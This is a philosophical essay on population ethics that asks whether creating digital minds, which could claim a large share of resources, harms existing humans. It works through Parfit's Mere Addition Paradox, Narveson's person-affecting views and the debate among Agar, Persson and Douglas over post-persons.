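# Does creating digital minds harm existing humans if it will oblige them to share their resources?

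## Digital minds, the two-step argument and the objection to it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose life can go well or badly for it. A detailed simulation of a human brain might be one, and so might an AI system with a quite different design. If people learn to make such minds, they will face the moral questions of whether to make them and what humans would owe them afterwards. A new mind with a good life does not seem to harm anyone merely by existing. But once it exists, it may have a claim to a share of what humans own, and a large enough population of such minds might have a claim to most of it.

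Many writers use the term more narrowly and require consciousness, including Mogensen, Saad and Butlin in *Digital Minds* and Caviola and Saad (2025) in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists. In practice the two definitions probably cover much the same minds, since the survey's median respondent gave only a 10% chance that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience. The median respondent also thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle, and put the chance that someone will have created one at 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think the subject important, so the figures are weak evidence about dates. They are better evidence that people who have thought about digital minds consider them possible.

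### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds could turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can. They call such a being a super-beneficiary. The term replaces "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways a digital mind might gain so much well-being from so few resources. Some, such as having very intense pleasures or preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, depend on a particular theory of well-being, but three are fairly general.

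Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Digital minds could also be cheaper to support, since they need no food or medicine and virtual goods tend to cost less than houses and cars. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months of life instead of one, which in a shortage would be a strong argument for giving it to the digital minds. Digital minds might also experience thousands of years in one calendar year, because computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

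These premises are open to dispute. The post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, by a critic working for Arb Research, fairly points out that large numbers of digital minds increase the group's combined claim without making any single mind a super-beneficiary. It also says that Shulman and Bostrom assume digital minds will need few resources to maintain, without giving much evidence for this. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that not everyone accepts that a mind gains more welfare from experiencing more subjective time.

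Caviola and Saad's respondents were doubtful too. When asked what share of all digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind, they most often answered zero, and the median answer was 7.5%. But the question covered only minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. It excluded a mind with an ordinary human capacity that costs a hundredth as much to run, though this would be a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. Such minds would still be enough to cause problems over resources, especially in large numbers. The respondents were much less sceptical about how numerous digital minds would be. Assuming the first digital mind arrives by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its arrival.

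### Person-affecting views

Whether anyone has a reason to create such minds depends on a dispute in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and who they should be. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Derek Parfit contrasts two forms that a principle of beneficence can take. Under an impersonal principle, people should increase happiness wherever it occurs, while under a person-affecting principle, they should do what affects people for the better. On a person-affecting view, welfare gives a reason for or against an act only if the act is better or worse for particular people. Jan Narveson, who did most to introduce the idea, summarized it in a 1973 slogan that Pummer quotes in *Adding Happy People*: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

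Narveson (1967), *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, had already argued for this with a story. The king of an imaginary country called Fervia announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise sharply. The reason is that a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. The average rises, but no Fervian is any happier than before, because the king has only changed the group over which he takes the average. Narveson thinks that anyone who wants to have a child because the child would be happy, and so would raise the general happiness, makes the same mistake. The child is not happier than it was before birth, because there was no child then to be happy or unhappy.

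Broome (2005) describes the common intuition of neutrality as the view that an added person's well-being counts neither for nor against adding them, but that the pleasure they give to others and the harm they do by their demands on resources both count. Suppose that the Martians in Narveson's story are poor, and that Fervian law entitles every citizen to an equal share of the treasury. The Fervians would then have a good person-affecting reason to object to the annexation.

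### Ten humans and ninety digital minds

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The ten humans are the same people throughout, and all are alive when the decision to create digital minds is made.

| | Humans | Digital minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 100 each | none | 1,000 |
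| A+ | 10 at 105 each | 90 at 20 each | 2,850 |
| B | 10 at 40 each | 90 at 40 each | 4,000 |

A contains only humans, who live well. In A+, they have created 90 digital minds, whose lives are modest but worth living and whose work leaves each human slightly better off. In B, the humans and digital minds share everything equally. Total wellbeing is highest in B, although nobody there lives as well as the humans in A. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit illustrates how this can happen by noting that two bottles that are each more than half full hold more than one full bottle.

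The two-step argument runs through these three outcomes in order.

1. Moving from A to A+ is acceptable. Every human gains, and the digital minds have lives worth living, so there is nobody for whom the move is worse.
2. Once A+ exists, moving from A+ to B is required. The digital minds are far worse off than the humans, and they would gain more from a transfer than the humans would lose.
3. If a first step is acceptable, and a second step is required once somebody has taken the first, then people may take both.
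4. So humans may be led permissibly from A to B, where each of them has 40 instead of 100.

The two-step argument is related to Parfit's argument about "mere addition", his term for adding people who have lives worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice.

The second premise has considerable support. Between A+ and B, the humans lose 65 units of welfare each, or 650 in all, while the digital minds gain 20 each, or 1,800 in all, which is nearly three units gained for each one lost. This ratio is modest compared with those in the literature. Hong describes a case in which the resources for one happy human life could support ten digital lives, each with a hundred times the welfare. Someone who cares about equality more than totals will also prefer B, since it removes a gap of 85 between the two groups.

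The duty to share does not depend on utilitarianism either. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, an equal payment to every member of society, funded by taxes. If digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do, and their numbers grow quickly, the payment would have to shrink until a human could no longer live on it. The critic at Arb Research replies that fairness need not mean equal payments. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits, and hardly anyone thinks this unjust, so a state might pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. The reply seems right that sharing does not require equal payments, but it does not show that humans could keep what they have in A+, where they are at 105 and the digital minds are at 20.

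All of this assumes that digital minds have moral claims as strong as a human's would be in the same position, which many people deny. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, that even conscious ones would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that granting them personhood would be disastrous. But they do not rule out artificial consciousness altogether, and the puzzle concerns minds that have welfare, whatever their design.

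On the other side, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If they are right about origins, humans cannot discount a digital mind's claims on the ground that it was manufactured recently. We therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that these claims are genuine and that step two holds.

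### Creating and sharing

Shulman and Bostrom treat the two steps as separate questions. They first ask how to view the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries, and then how to respond if super-beneficiaries already exist, perhaps in great numbers. The separation makes sense because person-affecting views matter a great deal to the first question, which requires deciding whether the good lives of possible minds count for anything. Shulman and Bostrom observe that these complications no longer arise once the minds exist. They are then particular individuals whom a transfer would make better off, and a person-affecting view has to count them like anyone else.

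They also note that the answer to the second question might affect the answer to the first. One could argue, they write, that humans have a reason not to create super-beneficiaries because such beings would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, which humans would then have to hand over. (They credit Nicholas Agar with a similar argument about "posthumans".) They add that if duties are owed only to existing people, and creating super-beneficiaries would harm existing people, then there is a duty not to create them. They do not ask whether having to share would be a harm of the relevant kind, though the argument depends on it.

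This idea predates the literature on digital minds. Narveson suggested in 1967, without defending the view, that people have a duty not to have children whenever this would substantially reduce the happiness of others, and that nobody has a right to produce a child who would be a burden on the public. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, reports a similar view from Gregory Kavka, who compared creating people to making promises. Someone who has already made a promise and can keep only one should not make another. Likewise, people should not add to the population if this would leave them less able to do well by those who already exist.

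McMahan finds a weakness in the comparison between creating people and making promises. Kavka also thought it valuable to create happy people, but making extra promises has no comparable value. A defender of Narveson's slogan can still keep the comparison, because on that view the happiness of possible people is no more a reason to create them than the chance to keep a promise is a reason to make one.

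Applied to digital minds, this becomes the side-effect objection. It has four premises.

1. Creating the digital minds foreseeably gives rise to duties to transfer resources to them.
2. Meeting those duties leaves existing humans worse off than they would have been if nobody had made the minds.
3. That loss counts as a harm done by the creation.
4. Person-affecting views forbid creation that does such harm.

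If all four are true, anyone who holds a person-affecting view should reject the first step of the two-step argument. The humans in A should compare A with B rather than with A+, where they would have 105, because they can see that A+ will oblige them to go on to B. In B, each of them is 60 worse off than in A. The digital minds' good lives do not offset this loss on a person-affecting view, because those minds would have lost nothing if nobody had made them.

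Each premise is open to doubt, and the following sections test them in turn. Narveson's later work casts doubt on the first. In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson still holds that people may have children only so long as this imposes no significant costs on others, but adds that the parents should bear the costs and that other people normally have no duty to help. If the same were true of digital minds, their makers would owe them support and everyone else could keep their money. The second premise depends on how much the minds produce and how much they are owed. In the example, each human can give up 5 units and still be no worse off than in A, and more productive minds would widen that margin.

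The third premise is open to question because people who hand over what they owe do not usually complain that the creditor has harmed them. Any harm here may come from the sharing, not the creation. The fourth premise is very close to a principle McMahan quotes from Narveson's 1978 work, that new people should not be added at the expense of those who otherwise exist, even if total utility would rise. McMahan thinks this plainly follows from caring only about effects on people for better or worse. But person-affecting views differ over whose losses count and how much, and some may allow creating digital minds.

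Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, agrees that making super-beneficiaries would probably oblige humans to promote their interests at human expense. But Conklin opposes making them largely because they would use up finite minerals and energy, which would threaten their own survival as well as humanity's. The side-effect objection does not depend on this threat. It would apply even if B were stable and everyone in it had a life worth living, so long as the ten humans would have been better off in A.

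## Mere addition and additions that affect others

The side-effect objection applies only if the new minds make existing humans worse off. Mere addition excludes this by definition. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) sets three conditions for mere addition, each of which removes an ordinary reason for regretting that somebody exists. The extra people must have lives worth living, since some people suffer so much that their lives are bad for them. They must affect no one else, since some people make life worse for others. Their existence must also involve no social injustice. Parfit needs this third condition because the extra people in the argument are worse off than everyone else, and if people knew about this inequality and could remove it, leaving it in place might be unjust.

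To satisfy the conditions, Parfit separates the two groups in A+ by the Atlantic, which nobody has yet crossed. One group lives very well in Europe, Asia and Africa. An equally large group in the Americas lives less well, but their lives are also worth living. Neither group knows the other exists, so neither can help, rob or neglect the other. A is the same world with the Americas uninhabited, perhaps, as Parfit suggests in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, because the Bering Strait opened before anyone had walked across. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, at about four-fifths of the level in A.

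Parfit thinks that most people hold three beliefs about these outcomes:

- A+ is not worse than A.
- B is better than A+.
- B is worse than A.

They cannot all be true. If B is better than something that is not worse than A, then B cannot be worse than A. Parfit calls this the Mere Addition Paradox.

Anyone who thinks A+ is worse than A has to wish that the people in the Americas had never lived, even though their lives were good for them and bad for nobody. Arguing that A+ must be worse than A because it is worse than B, which is worse than A, doesn't help. That rejects one of three inconsistent beliefs only because it conflicts with the other two, and the same reasoning would justify rejecting either of the others.

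Equality and beneficence support the belief that B is better than A+, just as they support the second premise of the two-step argument. But Parfit has the change come about slowly through natural events, perhaps over two centuries, while the groups are still out of contact, so no one redistributes anything. In reply to the view that equality matters only within a single society, Parfit describes two people, Rich and Poor, whose societies cannot communicate. A helper can either save Rich from a decline or raise Poor to the level Rich would otherwise fall to, and Poor would gain more than Rich would lose. Parfit expects that most people would think it better to help Poor.

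### Benign addition

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, changes one detail of the argument so that the outcome with the extra people is also better for everyone else. Huemer calls this benign addition. In the example, world A contains one million people with welfare 100. In A+, the same million have welfare 101, and another 99 million people have welfare 1. In Z, all 100 million have welfare 3. Total welfare is 100 million in A, 200 million in A+ and 300 million in Z.

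The extra point of welfare rules out one way that Parfit had left open to deny that Z is better than A. Parfit suggested that one thing can be "not worse" than another without being at least as good. A novelist and a poet competing for a prize might be like this. Neither is worse than the other, and that could still be true if a slightly better poet replaced the first one. If A and A+ are only roughly comparable in this way, a long series of steps, each to something not worse than the last, could still end in something worse than the start. But if A+ is better than A, and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A.

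The extra point also answers people who share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. They may see no reason to prefer A+ when it leaves the original million unaffected. But when the original million gain, Huemer argues, A+ is better whether or not the welfare of possible people counts. Huemer supports this with the Modal Pareto Principle: if everyone who would exist in either of two worlds would prefer one of them out of self-interest, that world is better as far as welfare is concerned. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, finds this principle compelling because it expresses the idea that ethics is fundamentally about individual people, and thinks that having to reject it is a real drawback.

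The running example is a case of benign addition, because the digital minds' work makes the humans better off. It is not strictly mere addition, since the work affects the humans, but nobody would complain about a benefit. If A+ were permanent, even Narveson would have a reason to create the minds.

In Z, however, Huemer's original million drop from 101 to 3, which is 97 less than they had in A. The Modal Pareto Principle ranks A+ above A because everyone concerned would prefer A+. It does not apply to A and Z, because the original million would prefer A and the other 99 million would prefer Z. Huemer ranks Z above A only by combining the two steps.

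### The "trick" objection

In both the book and the article, Parfit anticipates the complaint that his argument involves "a kind of trick". When he compares A with A+, the extra people's existence is bad for no one. But by the time the argument reaches B, the original group is worse off, so the objector concludes that adding the extra people was bad for that group after all. This complaint is nearly the same as the side-effect objection.

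Parfit replies by restating the argument so that nobody adds anyone. Suppose that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century, such as the ninth, and that it never turned into B. Most people could not honestly say that it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived. It is also hard to deny that a change from A+ to B would have been for the better. These two judgments are enough to produce the paradox. In this version, neither group was there first, and the better-off group lost nothing through the other's existence, since the change never happened. Huemer understands "adding" in much the same way. To add people to a world is to imagine a second world like the first but with more people, and this need not be an event in time.

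Another suggestion, which Parfit credits to Michael Tooley and others, is that A+ is worse than A only if A+ could have turned into B. Parfit finds this implausible as a claim about outcomes, because how good A+ was compared with A cannot depend on whether some third outcome that never came about was possible. But he concedes that a similar claim about what people ought to do might be plausible, since whether someone should do something can depend on what else they could do. He defends the same point at more length in *Acts and Outcomes*, a 1996 reply to the philosopher David Boonin-Vail.

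This concession matters a good deal for digital minds. The restatement preserves a puzzle about how good certain outcomes are, but the two-step argument is about a decision that must be made by the people who stand to lose from it. In Parfit's ninth-century version, there is no reason to fear what A+ will lead to, because everyone knows what happened afterwards. The ten humans in A, who exist before the digital minds do, have no such assurance.

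The post *repugnance and replacement* treats the three worlds in Huemer's example as possible futures for one million people who exist now. If they could choose A+ and stay there, they would each gain a point. If A+ will oblige them to move on to Z, they are choosing between staying at 100 and ending up at 3.

The humans could also accept that B is the best of the three outcomes and still object to creating the minds. Parfit's paradox challenges the belief that B is worse than A, but the side-effect objection relies only on the claim that B is worse for the ten humans.

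Parfit discusses a proposal along these lines, on which it would be wrong to bring about A+ when B is possible, because B is better than A+, and wrong to bring about B when A is possible, because A is best, so people should choose A. He answers that this ignores the paradox instead of solving it. His answer is fair if the question is how good the outcomes are. But people deciding whether to build digital minds could leave that question open if they had another reason to think it wrong to build them. In 1996, Parfit insisted that anyone who thinks it wrong to bring about B, but doesn't think B the worse outcome, has to explain why it is wrong. The side-effect objection at least offers an explanation, which is that creating the minds harms people who already exist.

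Some versions of the argument do involve a decision, but they give it to somebody who won't have to share their own resources. In *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, Rendall imagines that you can populate a second continent without the knowledge of the people on the first, and can later redistribute between the two. Rendall writes that mere addition makes nobody worse off, but that once the new people exist, it is hard to see how one could decently refuse to redistribute. That seems right. But whoever makes this choice apparently lives on neither continent, and so loses nothing by being impartial.

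Parfit also has a version about what people ought to do. Humans live extremely well on the Earth's surface for two thousand years. Scientists then predict that the Sun will become much hotter, so people dig caves, where their descendants live for many thousands of years. Life in the caves is much worse but still worth living. Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the people who dig the caves have any moral reason not to have children, which seems right. But these children can't take anything from the people of the previous two thousand years, because almost all of them are dead. Parfit then supposes that scientists had predicted the change at the start. The people on the surface could then perhaps have given the cave-dwellers large benefits at some sacrifice to themselves, and some would say that they ought to. If so, the later lives do burden the earlier people, even though the two groups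 never meet.

### Met and unmet claims

The ninety digital minds in the running example work for the humans rather than living across an ocean from them. The humans know how the digital minds live and could make them better off, so the inequality between the two groups is known and removable. Parfit thought these two features might make an inequality unjust.

If the humans meet the minds' claims, each human falls from 105 to 40, so the minds' existence affects others for the worse. If the humans refuse, they stay at 105, but the minds stay at 20 alongside people who owe them more, so the minds' existence involves injustice. Neither case is mere addition, which would be possible only if the minds had no claims.

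Benign addition avoids only part of this problem. If the claims are small, the humans can meet them out of what they gain in A+. If the claims are large and the humans meet them, they end up worse off than in A, and the addition is no longer benign. If the humans refuse, everyone's welfare is as Huemer's argument requires. But Huemer compares worlds only "with respect to utility" and assumes that they are alike in justice, freedom and other values. A world where humans withhold what they owe differs from A in justice. The argument may still show that this world contains more welfare in a better pattern, but not that humans are permitted to create it.

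A defender of the two-step argument could reply that the duty to share is a duty of beneficence. Failing to be generous is not obviously unjust, so A+ might meet the condition about injustice even if the humans keep everything. This may be right about the word "injustice", but it does not strengthen the first step. If the argument's second premise is true, the humans can stay in A+ only by doing wrong, whichever kind of duty they neglect. Denying that B is an improvement would not help the humans either. Parfit reports a suggestion by the philosophers Frances Kamm and J. L. Mackie that people could have an egalitarian duty to turn A+ into B even though the change would not make the outcome better.

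Badly off people may have no claim to more, even when they live alongside people who are better off. In another version of the argument, Parfit puts both groups in the same society and supposes that one is worse off because its members are deaf and nobody can cure them. This is not unjust, and it is hard to believe that the deaf people should never have existed. Parfit then supposes that a cure becomes possible, and that it would burden the other group less than it would benefit the deaf people. It is now hard to deny that providing the cure would make things better.

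Digital minds would be like the incurably deaf people if no amount of money or computing power could raise their welfare above 20. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries are at the opposite extreme, because they turn resources into welfare very efficiently. This efficiency makes creating them attractive, but it also gives them strong claims to resources once they exist. Humans might look for ways to prevent these claims, but they could not rely on the minds being impossible to help.

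### How the inequality arose

Someone might still say that the gap in A+ is innocent because the humans created it by giving the digital minds lives worth living, though less good than their own, and not by impoverishing them.

Parfit made a similar argument in 1984. He claimed that inequality makes an outcome worse if some existing people are worse off than others, but not if it comes about because there are extra people whose lives are worth living, though less good. In a footnote to the 1996 article, he calls the 1984 presentation flawed and says he was wrong to claim that the badness of the inequality in A+ could depend on how it came about.

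The condition about social injustice can still hold despite this admission, because whether an inequality is unjust may well depend on what people know and what they can do about it. But the condition loses some support that it had in 1984, when Parfit could also say that inequality produced by mere addition was no reason to think the outcome worse. If a gap of 85 would be bad between two groups of humans, it is just as bad between humans and minds they have recently made.

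This only slightly weakens the Atlantic case. As Parfit argues in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the inequality may seem a bad feature of A+, but it hardly shows that the people in the Americas should never have lived. The makers of digital minds are in a more awkward position, because they can say the same about creating the minds but cannot use the minds' origin as an excuse for leaving them at 20.

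### Competition and duty

Some of the burden that digital minds place on existing humans would come from ordinary competition, since they would need electricity, chips and land, and could drive up the price of all three. Parfit lists similar effects of human population growth, such as worse housing, overcrowded schools and more pollution. He also points out that population growth can benefit existing people, for instance when slow growth helps the economy, and thinks that effects on existing people raise no new moral questions.

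How much newcomers compete with existing people for resources doesn't depend on whether the newcomers have welfare. A data centre that forecasts the weather raises the price of electricity as much as one that runs happy minds on the same amount of power.

Duties to digital minds arise only because the minds' lives can go better or worse. These duties could be expensive even if the minds used almost no resources. For example, a mind that runs on a few watts might still be entitled to the same basic income as everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom write of "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence", so humans might also have to share political power.

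One way to tell the two kinds of loss apart is to ask what humans would lose if they ignored the minds' claims. In the running example they would lose nothing, because they would stay at 105, which already includes whatever the minds consume and whatever their work is worth. The whole fall from 105 to 40 comes from duty. The two losses would be harder to separate in real cases, because a duty to keep a mind running is partly a duty to let it keep using electricity that humans want for themselves.

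The difference matters for the claim that creating digital minds harms existing humans. A human who can no longer afford electricity because of the minds suffers a loss whether or not anyone behaves well. The ten humans in B, by contrast, each lost 65 units because they gave the digital minds what they owed them.

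## Whether a loss required by duty is a harm

The third premise of the side-effect objection is that creating the digital minds harms the ten humans, even though the humans give up only what they owe. At first glance, they are no more harmed than people who repay a loan.

The comparison with a loan is imperfect because borrowers agree to their debts. Suppose the law made you liable for any loan your cousin took out in your name. If your cousin borrowed heavily and spent the money, the bank would have a right to repayment, and you would have a serious complaint against your cousin but none against the bank.

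### Two accounts of harm

On a counterfactual account of harm, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Creating the digital minds therefore harms each of the ten humans by 60, the difference between A and B. The reason for the loss does not affect the size of the harm, which would be the same if the minds had stolen the resources.

On a moral baseline account, an act harms people only if it leaves them with less than they are entitled to. A thief harms you, but an official who collects a fair tax does not, although both leave you poorer. If humans are obliged to share once the digital minds exist, each human is then entitled to only 40, so the transfer takes nothing that is rightfully theirs.

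On the counterfactual account, many losses that hardly anyone would object to are harms, such as the customers a baker loses when a better bakery opens across the street. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives the example of Jane, a student who can't afford the latest textbook. Her classmates can, so she makes up the difference with a drug that improves her thinking. This makes her classmates less effective competitors. Douglas calls this a harm, but doubts that Jane has any reason to avoid it, because the classmates' advantage was probably unfair. Someone who prefers the moral baseline account could say that Jane doesn't harm them, and would still agree with Douglas about what she may do. The definition of harm therefore matters less than whether the humans' loss is a reason against creating the minds.

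Creating the minds also raises a difficulty for the moral baseline account, because it changes the baseline. In A, each human is entitled to 100, assuming the humans have divided things fairly among themselves. After the minds exist, each human is entitled to 40. The humans lose nothing they had a right to under the later baseline, but each loses 60 relative to the earlier one.

A defender of the two-step argument could say that people are entitled only to what remains after they have met the claims of everyone who exists. On this view, nobody has a right to keep the entitlements they started with. A defender of the side-effect objection could say that people also have a claim against anyone who adds to their duties without a good enough reason.

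### A stranger at the door

Suppose you live alone in a remote house. One night, in a snowstorm, a driver leaves a sick stranger on your doorstep and drives away. The stranger will die unless you take them in and pay for a doctor, which will use up most of your savings. You ought to help, and you do. The stranger has done nothing wrong.

Whether the driver did anything wrong depends on what else the driver could have done. If the driver found the stranger lying in the snow and yours was the only house for miles, the driver acted well. But if the driver had just passed a hospital that would have treated the stranger for free, and chose your house to save ten minutes, you have a good complaint. In both cases, you have the same duty to the stranger and pay the same amount. So we can't conclude from your duty to pay that the driver did nothing wrong.

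The makers of digital minds create someone in need, whereas both of these drivers find someone who is already in need. The makers are more like a driver who could bring the stranger into existence on your doorstep, with a life that will go well if you support them. This driver can't say that the stranger needed help anyway, so the only excuse is that the stranger's life will be good. People who think we have a reason to create good lives might accept this excuse if the life is good enough and you don't have to give up too much, but anyone who accepts Narveson's slogan has to reject it.

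You could also shut the door and keep your savings. The driver would then have cost you nothing, although you would have had to choose between paying and letting somebody die. If only welfare counts, you are not harmed in this version. Nor are the ten humans harmed if they refuse to share, so the side-effect objection assumes that they will do their duty or that somebody will make them.

### The complaint against the earlier choice

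The closest published dispute is about enhanced humans. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar argues that technologies for improving human thinking could produce "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people, whom Agar calls "mere persons". Higher status brings a stronger entitlement to benefits and stronger protection against harm. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons.

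The argument begins with emergencies in which it seems permissible to sacrifice people. For example, it may be right to sacrifice a few power plant workers to stop a reactor accident from destroying a town. But it isn't right to perform lethal experiments on people merely because others would benefit. Researchers do perform such experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and Agar considers this permissible.

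People may be safe from such experiments because they can reason about what to do, in which case they would still be safe after post-persons existed. Agar thinks it more likely that people are safe because nobody involved has a higher status than they do. If so, people would lose this protection once post-persons existed, and post-persons might be entitled to use them much as humans now use monkeys.

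Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. Mere persons could not then complain about the sacrifices that post-persons imposed, though they could complain about the earlier choice to create beings entitled to impose them. Agar describes post-persons as "especially morally needy" and points out that nobody has a duty to create them, so people can avoid having to meet those needs by not creating post-persons.

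To support this distinction, Agar imagines that climate change has caused a shortage of food and shelter, but that people distribute what remains perfectly fairly. Those who go without have no complaint against the distribution, although they can still complain about the earlier choices that caused the shortage.

Climate change reduces the supply of food, while new minds increase the number of claims on existing resources. The difference matters little to someone who goes without. It would matter if the new minds' gains could make up for that person's loss, but on Narveson's view they can't. Agar's distinction therefore applies to digital minds too. The humans in B may have a complaint against whoever decided to make the minds, but not against the minds for accepting a fair share.

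Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, agrees that it would be "foolish" to create beings who might be justified in sacrificing human interests to their own. That word fits when the creators themselves will bear the loss. But if a company makes digital minds that the public has to support, the company may not have been foolish. The public's complaint would be that the company ignored the losses its decision would impose on other people.

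### Persson's principle

In *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?*, Persson (2012) rejects an argument from Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End*. Persson thinks Agar overlooks the difference between permissible and impermissible harm. Only impermissible harm would give humans a reason to prevent enhanced people from coming into existence, and enhanced people who were also morally improved would be unlikely to cause it.

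If this principle is right, the third premise of the side-effect objection is false. Digital minds that accept what humans owe them do nothing impermissible, so the humans' loss, however large, would be no reason against creating them.

The principle is plausible in some cases. A tennis champion's likely defeat is no reason for organizers to exclude stronger players from a tournament. Likewise, Jane's classmates can't object to losing an unfair advantage. But Jane and the stronger players already exist and have a claim to compete. Before a digital mind is created, there is no one to have such a claim, and on a person-affecting view, deciding not to create one wrongs no one.

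Permissible losses matter when people are deciding whether to create someone. Children make large, justified demands on their parents' money, time and sleep. A couple who decide not to have a child because they can't afford one have a good reason, even though the child would do nothing wrong by needing their money. If Persson's principle applied to their decision, they would not have this reason.

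Persson could reply that the principle is about preventing other people from creating someone, not about deciding whether to create someone oneself. That is more plausible, since the neighbours have no business stopping a couple from having a child whom the couple can support. But those neighbours don't have to give up anything. Suppose instead that a manufacturer makes a very large number of digital minds near a small town, knowing that their lives will go well only if the townspeople support them with nearly everything they own. The minds ask for no more than a fair share, and the townspeople give it because they ought to. Nobody does anything wrong after the minds exist. If only impermissible harm by the minds mattered, the townspeople would have had no reason to stop the manufacturer, which is very hard to believe.

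The manufacturer does seem to cause impermissible harm by knowingly placing the townspeople under a ruinous duty, but Agar says the same about people who create post-persons. And to decide whether the manufacturer's act is impermissible, we have to consider the reasons against it, including the most obvious one, the townspeople's ruin. Persson's principle therefore fails as a reply to the side-effect objection. If it covers only what the new beings do, it gives the wrong answer about the manufacturer. If it also covers what their creators do, it leaves open whether creating them is permissible.

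Agar (2013) replies directly in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own* that Persson has criticized a more moderate conclusion than the one Agar favours. Agar adds that large benefits for enhanced people would not morally compensate for the "victimisation" of the worst-off unenhanced people. This answer is weaker than the complaint against the earlier choice. The word "victimisation" suggests that somebody mistreats the unenhanced, which Persson thinks unlikely. Whether benefits to one group can make up for losses to another is also a different question from whether permissible losses matter at all.

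In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Rakić (2015) argues, contrary to Agar, that people have a duty to create post-persons, provided that these are morally better than humans. Rakić thinks post-persons would probably not destroy humanity, partly because they would owe their existence to it. But Rakić argues that if they did decide to, their decision would be morally superior to the human wish to survive, because they would be better judges of what is right.

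Even if their judgment were perfect, that would show only that they made the right decision in the situation they faced, not that anyone should have put them in it. A court may be right to order a careless driver to pay for an accident, but that doesn't justify causing the accident.

### Compensation and the value of new lives

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, describes what Agar fears as a "meta-harm", meaning that people become more liable to permissible harm. Douglas notes, for example, that people usually think it permissible to run a democracy that children can't vote in and that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings with far greater abilities might be equally entitled to set up political institutions too complicated for ordinary humans. Humans would then be liable to a kind of exclusion that nobody may impose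 on them now. Douglas does not dismiss such losses on the ground that they are permissible, as Persson does, but gives other reasons to doubt that they make it wrong to create post-persons.

Humans might be compensated for their loss. In this debate, a harm is compensated if the people harmed receive benefits that leave them no worse off overall. Agar thinks post-persons would be unlikely to provide enough benefits to humans, given how little humans do for the animals they use. Experiments on rhesus monkeys may help researchers treat Parkinson's disease, but a doctor who put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list would meet fierce objections.

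Douglas replies that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treat animals only in morally justified ways, and it isn't clear that those animals would be worse off than if humans had never existed. That would depend on how much compensation morality requires. This is a good reply to Agar's comparison with monkeys, but it bears on the second premise of the side-effect objection, since humans who receive enough compensation have no net loss. It does not challenge the third premise.

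The other reason is that the value of the new lives might outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that has all the sentient animals that now exist but no persons. Adding them would make life worse for the animals, who would receive no compensation, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that this would be wrong. If it wouldn't be, the lives of post-persons might also justify some harm to humans.

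This exposes a gap in Agar's argument. Agar concludes that people should not create post-persons because doing so would probably cause humans serious losses and nobody has a duty to do it. But there can be good reasons to do something that isn't a duty. Nobody has a duty to build a concert hall, yet the pleasure it will give audiences can justify some construction noise for the neighbours. Agar needs to show either that the good lives of post-persons are no reason to create them or that the losses to humans outweigh that reason.

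Anyone who accepts Narveson's slogan has already taken the first of these options, and so has nothing to weigh against the humans' loss. Douglas's reply therefore succeeds against Agar's argument as it stands, but it succeeds against the side-effect objection only if this kind of person-affecting view is false.

The case of the animals gives some reason to think that it is. If animals matter morally, someone who accepts Narveson's slogan seems committed to saying that the observer should leave the world without persons, and many people will find this hard to accept. But the observer, like the person in Rendall's example who redistributes between two continents, loses nothing either way. The people who judge the case also belong to the species that benefits, and they might be less sure if the observer were asking whether to add post-persons to a world of humans.

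Douglas also points out that existing people might become post-persons themselves. If they kept their identities, the change would benefit them, which would count even on a person-affecting view. Humans might similarly benefit from becoming digital minds if a person could survive as a computer simulation of their own brain. In the running example, though, none of the ten humans becomes a digital mind.

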